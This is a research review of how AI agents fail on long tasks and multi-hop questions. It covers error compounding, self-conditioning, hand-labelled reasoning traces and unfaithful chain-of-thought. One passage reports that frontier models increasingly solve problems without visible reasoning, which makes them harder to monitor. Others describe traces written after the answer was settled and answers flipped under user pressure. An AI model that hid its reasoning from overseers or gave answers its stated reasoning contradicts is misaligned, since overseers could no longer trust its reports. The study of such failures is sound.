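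Ord dropped the hypothesis in February 2026. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that every model's failure rate fell over the course of a task. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this. The same curve could come from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

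For the same reason, a good fit to the product rule is weak evidence. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that models come close to the rule on math problems, but a mixture of other patterns could produce the same fit.

Repeated runs on the same task provide the missing information. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the risk of failure therefore depends on which task the agent gets. In one version of the data, Zhao's own estimates for five leading models are evidence against a falling failure rate. In a later version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

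Errors can also cluster because one causes the next. If 100 chains of ten steps contain 50 errors in total, accuracy per step is 95%. About 60 chains will have no errors if the errors are independent, but 75 will have none if each chain that goes wrong contains two errors on average. Assuming independence would then underestimate how often the model finishes a chain without error, although a chain that has gone wrong is less likely to recover when errors cluster this way.

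### A task that tests only execution

To test whether errors cause more errors, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no recall or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. In their example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39.

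The first experiments gave models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families one word per turn and had them reply with only the total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the chain-length formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted longer, although the task doesn't use the extra knowledge they store.

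Models were almost perfect at looking up values or adding two numbers when that was all they had to do. They slowly got worse when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and did worst when they also had to look the numbers up. So the main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop was not just old mistakes carrying forward. The longer prompt or the model's own earlier errors might have made new mistakes more likely.

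To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's answers before turn 100 with a mix of right and wrong ones in chosen proportions. When every earlier answer was right, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models also became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Hard items can't explain this effect, because the researchers chose where the errors went.

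Making the models larger solved only the problem of length. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but became less accurate as errors were added to those turns. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the prompt contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

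Trained reasoning did solve this problem. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning traces did not refer to the earlier answers. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, or because the set-up removed the traces of earlier turns from the history.

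Prompting was a poor substitute. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still made errors at the same rate as in their history, though this is hard to test because errors planted in a written trace tend to make it contradict itself. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the rechecks then filled up its prompt. Rechecking hardly helped the Qwen3 models that already reasoned.

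Without any reasoning, the model did better when it was shown only its most recent turns. Majority voting helped little, though it had succeeded on the Towers of Hanoi. One likely reason for the difference is that Meyerson and colleagues' system for that puzzle left the history out of the prompt for every vote.

Self-conditioning can't have shortened the chains in the first experiment, because scoring stopped at the first mistake, and until then a model has no mistakes of its own to copy. Self-conditioning makes a chain that has already gone wrong less likely to recover.

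A later experiment found the same lack of recovery in every run. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process and number a list of records with reasoning off. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct number, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that being corrected also helped two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a task with tools.

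### The lengths that models reached

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With written steps, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. The last column of the table applies the product rule to these results to calculate the error rate each length implies.

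| Reasoning model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The lengths are approximate, because the leading models had only 20 to 50 tries at each length. A model can also add numbers in any order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do all at once. Again, models did far better with written steps, and without them they couldn't multiply even two matrices.

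These are all 2025 models, and nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the same task. On other tasks, newer models still do worse as the number of steps grows. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 long problems in subjects such as chemistry and chess. Leading models can manage each step on its own, but at the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. The models also had to plan how to solve each problem, so not all of their failures were mistakes in carrying out the steps.

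*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score with only a few. The decline was much smaller when the same model used OpenAI's coding tool, so it depends on the set-up as well as the model.

### From sums to factual questions

Factual hops are harder for models than looking up a word and adding its value. At the error rate implied for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the table, a six-step chain of lookups and additions would fail about 1% of the time. Gemini missed 26% of Astaraki and colleagues' chemistry questions, which had one to four hops, even with the needed paragraphs in the prompt. GPT-5 could add up a list 18 times as long as Gemini could, but did two points worse on the chemistry questions.

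Skill at long sums is a poor guide to skill at short chains of facts, at least for reasoning models. In the sums set by Sinha and colleagues, the dictionary states every value in the same form and gives each word only one. In a multi-hop question, a paragraph may describe the bridge entity without naming it, mention a competing entity, or support two answers. The model also has to split the question into hops, whereas Sinha and colleagues supplied the steps for the sums. Mistakes in carrying out a known plan probably cause few of the errors on questions of two to six hops.

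Closed-book questions also require recall, which is much less reliable than looking up a word. At GPT-5's recall rate of about 95% with reasoning on, the product rule predicts 74% accuracy on six-hop questions. Hops also differ in difficulty, unlike additions. In Omanic, the fourth hop accounts for about half of the loss that the product rule predicts for GPT-5.4 with written steps.

Self-conditioning should matter less for short chains too. In a six-hop question, a model can make at most five errors before the last hop, and one is usually enough to make the final answer wrong. The momentum that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues reported looks similar to self-conditioning, but it may only reflect how obscure each subject was. An experimenter could check by using Sinha and colleagues' method and planting wrong answers about unrelated subjects before asking for the next fact.

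Scores on real multi-hop questions don't follow the product rule closely. On NOVELHOPQA, models given only the needed paragraphs scored 93.2% on four-hop questions, while the rule predicts 79% from their one-hop score, perhaps because those hops don't depend on one another. On MuSiQue, the small search model in *Knowing When to Ask* scored 10% on four-hop questions, below the 16% the rule predicts from its two-hop score.

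In both cases the longer questions also differed in content and may have involved harder facts. A cleaner test would be to extend the same chain one hop at a time and ask the model each version several times. Zhao recommends a similar approach for agents, because researchers can tell whether the risk of failure changes during a task only if they observe that task at several lengths.

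## Reading the traces by hand

Researchers read the traces and label the steps to find where a chain fails, because scores on long questions only show how often it fails. They usually give the model the documents, so missing knowledge and recall failures should cause few of the errors they find. Reading traces is also the most direct way to find decomposition errors, because a model that works on the wrong sub-questions will often write them down.

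### Seven kinds of chain

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* tested six models on 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and four smaller Llama and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Annotators labelled all 1,440 responses, but the researchers kept only 1,080 because the supplied documents did not contain the answers to some questions.

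A hop in this study means taking information from a new document. The annotators compared the hops in each trace with the hops the question required, and put the trace in one of seven categories. The table illustrates the categories with the question "Who was president of the United States in the year the director of *Jaws* was born?", assuming that each fact comes from a different document.

| Category | Illustrative trace |
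|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. He was born in 1946. Harry Truman was president in 1946. |
| Right number of hops, some wrong | George Lucas directed *Jaws*. He was born in 1944. Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1944. |
| Too few hops, all correct | Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. He was born in 1946. |
| Too few hops, some wrong | George Lucas directed *Jaws*. He was born in 1944. |
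| Irrelevant hops at the end | Spielberg directed *Jaws*. He was born in 1946. Truman was president in 1946. Dwight Eisenhower succeeded Truman. |
| Irrelevant hops earlier on | Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws 2*, but that is a different film. Spielberg directed *Jaws*. He was born in 1946. Truman was president in 1946. |
| Question misread | *Jaws* came out in 1975. Gerald Ford was president in 1975. |

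The researchers developed these categories in three rounds. They began with four loose labels, including "overthinking" and "faulty", but annotators struggled to tell concise reasoning from insufficient reasoning. Annotators agreed more with each revision.

The seven categories describe the structure of a chain but don't explain its errors. In the second row, the model may have read the wrong paragraph or taken the wrong name from the right one. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) has separate labels for starting from the wrong passage and for failing to extract the bridge entity from the right one. The categories also don't cover the final answer, so a fully correct chain can still be followed by a wrong answer.

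For most models, about 80% of the traces on 2WikiMultiHopQA were fully correct. On MuSiQue, the figure was 45% to 65% for the larger models and lower for the smaller ones. The most common fault overall was taking too many hops.

The smallest Llama model produced fully correct chains for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. This is a steeper fall than the product rule predicts from the two-hop figure, which is 39% for three hops and 28% for four, but the samples were tiny. The published percentages are consistent with 30 two-hop, 19 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, so the 9% would be a single trace. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's results varied much less with the number of hops.

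Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned most reliably overall, but 45% of its four-hop traces contained irrelevant steps before or among the required ones. If there were 11 four-hop traces, 45% is five of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 77%.

Labelling one MuSiQue trace took a person about four minutes, so the researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which was about 20 times as fast. Depending on which model had written the traces, its labels matched the annotators' on 74% to 93% of the traces from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 65% to 76% from HotpotQA and 47% to 78% from MuSiQue. Labelling every 2WikiMultiHopQA trace fully correct would have matched the annotators about 80% of the time for most models, so the high agreement on that dataset is less impressive than it looks. On MuSiQue, agreement was lowest for the two smallest models, so the automatic labels were least reliable for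 the models with the weakest reasoning.

### When extra steps are harmless

The researchers' results don't fit well with their conclusion that correct answers come almost exclusively from fully correct chains. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy, although far fewer of its traces were fully correct. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly and 50% of its traces are fully correct, at least 35 of every 85 correct answers come from a flawed trace. The HotpotQA results don't fit well either, since extra hops were most common there and accuracy stayed high.

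*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* also claims that overthinking on 2WikiMultiHopQA almost always led to a wrong answer, which is even harder to accept. Annotators separately marked a trace as overthinking if it included needless details from the right documents or checked the same thing more than twice. They marked between 19% and 41% of each model's traces on that dataset as overthinking, yet the models' accuracy was supposedly near perfect. The claim can't be true if these figures are. Perhaps most wrong answers came with overthinking, but that is a different claim.

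The researchers also found that irrelevant hops did more damage early in a trace than at the end, but their definitions nearly guarantee this. A trace counts as having irrelevant hops at the end only if the model has completed all the required ones, while a trace with early irrelevant hops may have missed some of them.

Some of these extra hops are probably useful. In the *Jaws 2* row, the model opens a document and rejects it because it is about the wrong film. Rejecting distractors is part of the task on MuSiQue. Like the long answers on NoisyBench, extra hops may also result from the model's difficulty with the question rather than cause its error.

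In mathematics and science, reasoning models make many mistakes that don't affect their final answers. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked which earlier steps each step of a trace relied on. In the traces of three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace. When they explicitly replaced a step, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Language models did most of the labelling, and these traces can run to hundreds of steps, so the percentages may not apply to a chain of three facts.

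Results on multi-hop questions suggest the same, though less clearly. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compares plans of different lengths on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Plans with one more sub-question than the reference reached an F1 of 68.6%, compared with 47.9% for plans of the reference length and 40.8% for plans one sub-question shorter. The extra sub-question may not have caused the higher score. The reference length counts the facts behind each question, and a question that compares two films needs one more step to make the comparison, so the longer plans may belong to a type of question that models find easier.

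In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check each step of 437 traces against the supplied documents. The traces came from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two sets of logic questions. On the two multi-hop sets, 51.6% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. The sample isn't typical, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed. A step also counted as unsupported if the model brought in a true fact from memory, which would seldom make the answer wrong. Even so, the figure is evidence against the idea that a single unsupported step usually leads to a wrong answer.

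An automatic search for unsupported steps can fail to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In *StepGap* (2026), the checker flagged an unsupported step in 56 of 69 chains with wrong answers (81%) and in 12 of 13 chains with right answers (92%).

### Splitting the question wrongly

One example in *π-CoT* (Wan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) is to name the wife of a werewolf who taught Defense Against the Dark Arts at Hogwarts. A model could decompose this question wrongly in several ways. The right plan is to find the teachers in the *Harry Potter* books, keep the one who is a werewolf (Lupin) and look up his wife (Tonks).

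A model could misread the question and look for a teacher whose wife is a werewolf. It could drop the werewolf condition, leaving seven teachers and no way to choose between them. Or it could stop at the bridge entity and answer "Lupin". It could also take the steps in the wrong order, which is easier to see in a question about family. The father of Abraham Lincoln's wife was Robert Todd, but a model that swaps the two relations will look for the wife of Lincoln's father and may answer Nancy Hanks.

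A model that answers "Lupin" may never have planned the last hop, or it may have planned it and failed to find Lupin's wife. Only the first is a decomposition error. The final answer is the same in both cases, but the trace will often show which one happened.

Checking each step for accuracy will miss decomposition errors like the one in the Benchley trace, where every step is true. In an early, automated stage of their work, Pham and colleagues found that at least 97% of the faulty steps on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA involved mishandled evidence, such as an invented fact or an attribute given to the wrong person. That suggests faulty deduction is rare on these questions, but it provides little evidence about decomposition errors, because the scheme they used has no category for them.

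Few studies count decomposition errors directly. Nahid and Rafiei (2025), in *PRISM*, built a system in which GPT-4o splits a question into sub-questions and then selects paragraphs for them. They checked 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue by hand and attributed only 8% to decomposition errors, such as overly fine-grained sub-questions. Because the system splits the question in a separate stage, a model that plans and answers in one go may make more of these errors.

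Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested decomposition on a much larger scale. They gave nine models the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set with their paragraphs, and had the models write out every sub-question and mark how the sub-questions depended on each other. They compared the results with MuSiQue's own decomposition. The table gives the share of MuSiQue's steps and the share of connections between them that two of the models recovered.

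| Hops | Claude Sonnet 4.5: steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5: connections | Llama 3.1 70B: steps | Llama 3.1 70B: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 88.2% | 71.6% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 59.0% | 34.0% |

On four-hop questions, Llama produced on average about one step too few, while Claude produced slightly too many. Across all questions, GPT-5 recovered 93.4% of the steps. When Liu and colleagues supplied the steps and their answers, and the models only had to connect them, Claude's F1 for the connections was 99% and Llama's was 90%. Llama's main difficulty was therefore working out the steps.

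These figures don't translate directly into error rates. Liu and colleagues counted a step as recovered if another model judged it close enough in meaning to a reference step. "Who wrote *Jaws*?" might count as a match for "Who directed *Jaws*?", and a sensible plan that differs from the reference might fail. The models were also told to write a complete plan, which they may not do when they simply answer a question.

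Models given the right sub-questions still answered some of them incorrectly. When Liu and colleagues supplied the sub-questions but not their answers, Claude's answers had an F1 of 69.7% and GPT-5's only 46.8%. Wording probably explains some of this shortfall, since GPT-5 scored below Llama 3.1 70B. But for a strong model on MuSiQue, reading the paragraphs correctly seems at least as hard as splitting the question.

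### Turning the question into a formal query

The *π-CoT* method makes a model commit to a plan by first translating the question into Prolog, a programming language for logic. The Hogwarts question becomes a query in three parts: X taught the subject at Hogwarts, X is a werewolf, and X's wife is Y. The system searches for passages for each part in order, and the model extracts facts from them. A Prolog program then finds the values of X and Y that satisfy every part, and the model uses these results to write a final answer.

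Wan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on 500 questions from each standard set, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They assigned every answer that failed exact match to the first fault that applied. The table groups some of their smaller categories and gives each fault as a share of all questions.

| First fault | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed query or extracted fact | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
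| No fact found that satisfies part of the query | 13.2% | 18.2% | 35.8% |
| Search found none of the needed passages | 4.8% | 4.6% | 16.2% |
| Needed passage found, but fact not extracted | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Right answer in different words | 14.2% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Wrong answer with none of the faults above | 20.0% | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| Other | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| All wrong answers | 58.0% | 50.6% | 84.8% |

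The first row counts queries and facts that break Prolog's syntax, for instance because a quotation mark is missing. It leaves out queries that are valid Prolog but request the wrong information, so it doesn't show that decomposition errors are rare.

One such query came from a question asking who wrote "Turn Me On", as performed by the singer of "Chasing Pirates". The model's plan was to find the performer of each song, check that they were the same person and then find the writer of "Turn Me On". It found Norah Jones for "Chasing Pirates", but for "Turn Me On" it found a song by Sean Smith with the same title. The check failed and the query returned nothing. The plan should have used Norah Jones's name to find the right song, which would have led to its writer, John D. Loudermilk. This is a decomposition error, but in the table it counts as a missing fact.

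Wan and colleagues argue that most of these missing facts come from failed searches. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, facts were more than four times as likely to be missing when the search had not found the needed passages. On MuSiQue, though, the rate was 34% when the search had found them and 53% when it had not. Bad plans probably caused some of the cases in that 34%, but the breakdown doesn't separate these from cases where the model overlooked a fact. Bad plans could also explain some of the wrong answers in the sixth row. If all the errors in these two rows were decomposition errors, they would account for 57 of the 84.8 points lost on MuSiQue. The true figure must be well below that, but the data don't show how far below.

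In the breakdown, answers to between 9% and 14% of all questions were marked wrong only because of wording, as when the model answered "Alachua County" and the gold answer was "Alachua". Hand-reading found the same problem in *HopWeaver* (2025), where 18 of 49 GPT-4o answers that failed exact match were correct but in a different form. Another 29 were reasoning errors, and for the remaining two the supplied evidence was insufficient.

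When Wan and colleagues supplied the documents instead of searching for them, formal queries did no better than ordinary chain-of-thought on the three standard sets. They helped greatly on PhantomWiki, a benchmark about invented families in which one question can require following many people at once. Llama's F1 rose from 71.9% to 91.4% on the smaller version and from 41.7% to 56.9% on the larger. The same model was used for writing the plan and for reasoning freely, so the gain probably came from carrying out the plan more strictly, not from breaking the question down better. The method may not have helped on the standard sets because a chain with one bridge entity per hop leaves little to keep track of.

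### What a trace leaves out

Labelling the steps of a trace explains a wrong answer only if the model used those steps to reach it. A trace can leave out work the model did or include steps that had no effect on the answer.

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Its post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concerns oversight of AI agents, but the finding also matters for reading traces. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about six minutes.

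A missing step in a strong model's trace is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. The scheme in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* classifies a trace that goes straight from *Jaws* to 1946 as having too few hops, although the model may have identified Spielberg without naming him. Mathematics problems differ from chains of facts, however, and the open models Detkov and colleagues tested often failed to combine even two known facts without written steps. A hop missing from those models' traces is more likely to be a real omission.

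The opposite problem is a written step that comes too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses a probe, a small program that reads a model's likely answer from its internal activity, to estimate when the model settles on that answer. In some traces, the written reasoning was valid but came after the model had apparently settled. In others, the model's answer seemed to change internally, but the change did not appear in the text that followed. Three people sorted 100 such mismatches into five types and agreed fairly well (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Their agreement supports the categories more than it supports the probe, which could be wrong about when a model settles on an answer.

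The connections between written steps may also be misleading. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues compared the links a reader would draw between steps with a measure of how much one step influences another. They hid one step from the model and recorded how much its predictions for a later step changed. On competition mathematics, this measure predicted the reader's links barely better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. Either the model doesn't use its steps the way the text implies, or the measure is too crude to show that it does.

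Training can also improve answers without improving the steps. Pham and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they rewarded only correct answers in the required format, the model's F1 on multi-hop questions rose from 17.7% to 39.1%. But the share of its steps that another model judged to be supported by the documents fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that share to 74.6% but hardly changed F1, at 40.1%, so better-supported steps added little to the accuracy of the answers, at least for this small model.

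To test whether a faulty step caused a wrong answer, researchers can change that step and let the model continue. If replacing "George Lucas" with "Steven Spielberg" changes the final answer from Roosevelt to Truman, the name affected the answer. Sinha and colleagues, and also Serval, made similar changes to running totals and record numbers, but *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* relies on labels alone. It counts where faults appear in the text, and some of those faults may not have affected the answer.

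## Final answers that contradict a correct chain-of-thought

A model can get every hop right in its trace and still give the wrong final answer. Labels for individual steps miss this error, so researchers have to judge the trace and the answer separately. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations, shown here for the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

| Trace | Answer | Illustrative trace | Final answer |
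|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Sam Nujoma was the first president. Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Nujoma. | Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Right | Wrong | Sam Nujoma was the first president. Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Nujoma. | Sam Nujoma |
| Wrong | Right | Hage Geingob was the first president. Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Geingob. | Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Wrong | Wrong | Hage Geingob was the first president. Nangolo Mbumba succeeded Geingob. | Nangolo Mbumba |

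A wrong answer after a correct trace is a reasoning failure, but a right answer after a wrong trace is harder to interpret. In the table, the answer follows from the trace and is right by luck. But a model could also write the trace that ends with Mbumba and then contradict it by giving the correct answer, "Pohamba".

### Errors that only look like contradictions

Before a scorer can mark an answer, a program has to find it in the model's output. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several extraction rules on five open reasoning models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% with a rule that looked for a few fixed phrases such as "The answer is", and 89.6% with a rule that allowed for more wordings and symbols. Under the strict rule, hundreds of correct traces would appear to have wrong answers.

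Rules that extract the final answer can also pick up the wrong text. In one multiple-choice example, the model gave the text of an option instead of its letter, and a rule took a letter from the middle of the trace. When a question asks which option is *not* correct, a rule may select an option that the trace describes as correct.

Between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs on MMLU reached the 4,096-token limit before the reasoning had finished, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. For Qwen3-32B, the best extraction rule still extracted a wrong answer from 32% of these unfinished outputs. These cases are not contradictions, because the model had not finished its reasoning or given a final answer.

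A trace may also end with two candidate answers. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B had to say what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. In the trace, the model suggested 40% or 55% and added that it needed more data. Either figure would be consistent with that trace as a final answer but would not follow from it.

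### Flipping the answer at the last step

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictory answers to ordinary yes/no questions that compare two things, such as whether one film came out later than another. Each question needs two facts, so it is multi-hop, although it has no bridge entity. They asked every question in both orders ("Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?"), so one answer had to be yes and the other no. They collected ten responses to each question.

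Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked whether Belknap County, New Hampshire, is west of Newport County, Rhode Island. It placed Newport County on Rhode Island's eastern coast and wrote that Belknap County was west of that coast, but then answered no. Five of its ten responses contradicted their own reasoning in this way, but none did when the question was reversed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on a question about two places in Syria, Deir Huwayt and Qabu Shamsiyah. It answered wrongly seven times in ten, and Arcuschin and colleagues report that its reasoning was correct each time until the final yes or no. The one response they print doesn't quite match that description. It concludes that Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah and then answers "No", which is a contradiction only if the question was whether Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah. The paper lists the response under the reverse question,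 whether Qabu Shamsiyah is south of Deir Huwayt, and "No" is consistent with the reasoning there. The two questions were probably swapped by mistake.

To measure how common such problems are, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for pairs of questions in which a model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other. The errors also had to match the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. They call these pairs unfaithful, meaning that the written reasoning does not seem to have produced the answers. An automatic rater then labelled what had gone wrong in each pair. The last column below is the product of the two rates from the paper.

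| Model | Unfaithful pairs, out of 4,834 | Unfaithful pairs with answer flipping | Flipping as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5% | 68.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 58.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 1.8% | 93.7% | 1.7% |
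| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 7.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be as low as 1.2%, because the paper gives two different counts of its unfaithful pairs. None of these numbers is a rate per answer, since a pair can be labeled as flipping even if only some of its responses flipped, and the 50-point rule leaves out questions on which a model flips only occasionally. The rater's labels also agreed only moderately with other judgments.

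In many of the unfaithful pairs, each answer is consistent with its chain-of-thought. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually said Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* had over 800 pages when asked whether it was longer than *House of Leaves*, but about 600 when asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer. It could then answer yes to both questions, although the two page counts for *The Great Hunt* could not both be right.

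Reasoning models had fewer unfaithful pairs, partly because they sometimes gave no clear answer. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only 0.04% unfaithful pairs, but for 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer. With 64,000 tokens, this happened for only 6.5% of the questions, and the unfaithful share rose to 0.25%.

The model may lean towards yes or no before it writes anything. Arcuschin and colleagues trained a simple probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it read the prompt. The best probe predicted about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes across question types. They chose it from probes at many layers and positions, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. Nobody has yet changed this activity to see whether the flips stop.

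### Other rates without pressure from a user

Ovalle and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice exam questions, mostly about history and politics. A judge model read each reasoning trace with the final answer removed and tried to infer the answer. In English, the trace failed to support the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of responses. Qwen3-32B's rate was 0.9% with its thinking mode on and 2.2% with it off.

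These rates include inconclusive traces and correct answers with weak support. Combining them with the models' accuracy shows that only 0.4% to 1.7% of all English responses had a wrong answer that the trace didn't support. If the judge was reliable, correct traces with wrong answers are no more common than that.

The judge may not have been reliable, since it agreed with human readers on only 15 of 24 answers. In one published example, a trace rejects option A and argues for option D, which the model then chose. But the judge inferred A, so the response counted as a mismatch.

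The rates were higher in other languages and highest in Korean, at 8.5% to 13.3%. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that models reason less coherently in languages with non-Latin scripts. But they translated the responses into English before judging them, which could have introduced errors. Korean also had mismatch rates of 6% to 9% among right answers, compared with less than 3% for Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian. Something specific to Korean or its translation therefore probably raised the average.

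In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) manually checked 300 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 50 for each of six question sets. Manual checking avoids relying on a judge that may be faulty, but it limits the sample size. Only one response had a correct chain of thought but a wrong answer. They found no such cases among the 100 responses for the two multi-step logic sets, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, although the true rate for those sets could still be as high as 3%.

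The opposite combination, a wrong trace followed by a right answer, was much more common on those two sets, occurring in 7 of 50 responses on ProofWriter and 17 of 50 on ProntoQA. The researchers found signs that the model had gone back to statements in the question that its trace had missed. Luck probably helped too, because these questions have only a few possible answers.

None of these figures comes from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue, where most answers are names, dates or short phrases. A yes or no is easier to flip than a name, but a model can still answer with the bridge entity instead of the final one. Contradictions could therefore be more or less common on these datasets than in any of these studies.

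### When a user pushes back

Contradictions make up a much larger share of errors when a user keeps objecting to a right answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B questions and challenged each answer eight times. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim of expertise and a suggested wrong answer, but no new evidence. For each question the model first got right, they found the first round when its answer became wrong. A judge model then read the trace from that round, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and named the option the trace had reached.

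| Question set | Thinking mode | Questions on which the model gave way | Trace still right at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MT-Consistency) | On | 67 | 50.7% |
| General knowledge (MT-Consistency) | Off | 179 | 12.8% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | On | 40 | 50.0% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Off | 82 | 14.6% |
| School math (GSM8K) | On | 25 | 32.0% |

In one case, the model correctly answered that tonsillar tissue is commonly found between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options in its chain-of-thought and reached the same answer, but it gave a different option, "at all three sites", as its final answer.

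Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the mismatch between trace and final answer, but their percentages support this less strongly than it seems. On the general-knowledge questions, contradictions rose from 23 of 179 errors (12.8%) with thinking off to 34 of 67 (50.7%) with it on, while errors in which the trace didn't hold to the right answer fell from 156 to 33. Thinking mostly kept the model from being persuaded to abandon its reasoning, and contradictions became a larger share of the few errors left.

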